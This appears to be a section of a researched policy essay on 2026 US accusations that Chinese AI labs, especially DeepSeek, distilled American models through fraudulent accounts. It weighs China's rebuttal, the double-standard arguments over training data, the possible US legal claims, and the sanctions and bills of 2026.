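On 9 September, a day after the American agencies released their advisory, China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times. The ministry said distillation was a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. It promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies.

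"Groundless" is too strong, given how specifically Anthropic described the accounts, though Anthropic hasn't published the records. The ministry also defends distillation as a technique, but the agencies' main complaint is about how the Chinese companies got access and how much they took. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reports that the advisory itself accepts distillation as legitimate and useful in research. The ministry's reported statement doesn't address the fraudulent accounts.

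The ministry is right that American developers learn from each other's models. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk answered "Partly" and said that AI companies generally do this to each other. According to Interconnects, most startups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent.

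Not every developer distills rivals' models, however. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from doing so in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). This fits Lee and colleagues' identity test, in which ByteDance's Doubao gave almost no suspicious replies. ByteDance could follow such a rule more easily than DeepSeek, because it is far richer and has data from its other businesses. Still, its decision suggests that Chinese developers had a choice, and that at least one of them expected abstaining to slow its progress.

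According to Chen and Li, the ministry also said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. This is a poor comparison because DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets anyone use its outputs to train other models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic gave DeepSeek no such permission. xAI's use of OpenAI's models is a closer parallel, although Musk's admission doesn't establish that xAI used false accounts.

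### Training on other people's work

The double-standard argument is stronger when it is about where American companies got their own training data. Thousands of authors accused Anthropic of downloading their books in bulk from pirate libraries. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion in September 2025, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. After Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories, Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Musk's own company is open to the same criticism. *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* (Law360) reports that two publishers and a group of authors filed three lawsuits in November 2026, alleging that the companies behind xAI's Grok had trained it on pirated books.

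Just Security replies that the two kinds of conduct aren't equivalent, because DeepSeek and the others allegedly used fraudulent accounts to get around barriers, and because authors can hold American companies responsible in American courts, as the settlement with Anthropic shows. However, the article's case for sanctions rests on the danger that abilities taken from American models will reach China's military, not on the American companies having behaved well. That danger may justify government action, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek competed unfairly, since it would apply equally to abilities that DeepSeek had developed honestly.

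The disagreement is easier to resolve if we judge training on a text separately from how a company obtained it. American AI companies defend training on other people's writing as fair use. If they are right, they can't easily call it theft when DeepSeek trains on Claude's writing, but they can still object to the false accounts used to obtain it. Authors could likewise object that Anthropic downloaded pirated copies of their books instead of buying them. One could consistently condemn both the piracy and the false accounts without condemning either company for training on the text.

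A student model competes directly with its teacher, whereas a chatbot seldom replaces a particular novel, and that difference favours Anthropic. In DeepSeek's favour, someone presumably paid Anthropic for the answers DeepSeek received, while the book authors got nothing until they sued.

### What DeepSeek gives back

DeepSeek's defenders can also argue that it gives back more than it takes, because it publishes its weights and explains its methods in detail. American developers have used Chinese open models so widely that nearly 200 startups asked their government not to cut off access, according to Chen and Li. OpenAI and Anthropic can use the methods in DeepSeek's papers.

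Releasing its weights for free makes DeepSeek's conduct more useful to the public but doesn't compensate the companies it allegedly deceived. Users and small developers get most of the benefit, while OpenAI and Anthropic lose paying customers. DeepSeek also hasn't published its training data, the one thing it could release that would help settle the dispute.

Sokhansanj (2026) argues more broadly in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that the leading AI companies have themselves benefited from open-source software, published research and humanity's writing. Sokhansanj warns that if these companies could learn from everyone while preventing others from learning from their models, a few of them would gain even more control over AI. That is a good reason not to give them ownership of their models' answers, but it doesn't justify letting competitors lie about who they are.

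### What American law covers

Copyright law gives the accusers little support. Sokhansanj explains that a distiller doesn't copy the teacher's code, and that American copyright protects AI-generated text only where a human contributed enough of the authorship. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore probably hold no copyright in most of the answers DeepSeek collected. The leading laboratories haven't claimed patent infringement either.

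Breach of contract is more straightforward, though a court would have to decide who broke the contract. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories buy access from commercial resellers that run networks of fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek could argue that the reseller, not DeepSeek, had accepted the terms. Even a clear breach wouldn't be theft. Sokhansanj points out that if every violation of a website's terms counted as theft, the word would have no useful limit.

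A trade-secret claim faces a different obstacle, because the owner must have made reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, and any customer can see a model's ordinary answers. The accusers' best precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court let a company pursue a claim over the mass collection of insurance quotes that anyone could request online one at a time. But that case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. Toner also raises the possibility that a distiller who recreates a competitor's training data might be acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

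The claim of unfairness would be stronger if a distiller had obtained a model's hidden reasoning traces. Sokhansanj wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic alleged that large volumes of requests were being used to extract Claude's reasoning traces. If DeepSeek were among those responsible and had succeeded, it would have taken something Anthropic doesn't offer to any customer. The reconstructions Anthropic described in February support the claim less, because Claude wrote them as ordinary answers.

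The most promising claim is probably unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. Since then, someone who is allowed to see information generally doesn't break the Act by using it for a forbidden purpose, so ordinary violations of terms of service aren't enough. But getting around a barrier may break it. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to reach protected records.

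By that reasoning, the most useful evidence against DeepSeek would show that it lost access and then returned through disguised accounts. Prosecutors would need to connect the accounts that Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly blocked in 2024 with the disguised ones described in OpenAI's letter, and show that the people behind the later accounts knew of the block. Just Security considers this law a better fit than trade-secret law, but doubts that the United States could enforce an indictment against people in China.

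### Suits, sanctions and bills in 2026

Anthropic announced no lawsuit when it made its accusations in February, Lichtenberg reported, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have sued DeepSeek over distillation since. In its April memorandum, the White House proposed no penalties specific to DeepSeek. It offered to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate their defences and develop best practices with them, according to Security Management.

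The government came close to penalising DeepSeek by adding it to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the foreign companies on it. An interagency committee had approved the addition in 2025, but the administration held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to a Reuters report that Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) relayed in June. The committee made its decision before OpenAI's letter and Anthropic's count, so it could not have relied on either. Zhou wrote that, as of October, the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation.

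Congress has not passed a law on the subject either. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would authorise sanctions. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass the bill and put the accused laboratories on the Entity List.

In October, Harrigan and George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed a milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson notes that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the sharing and collaboration that open-model developers depend on.
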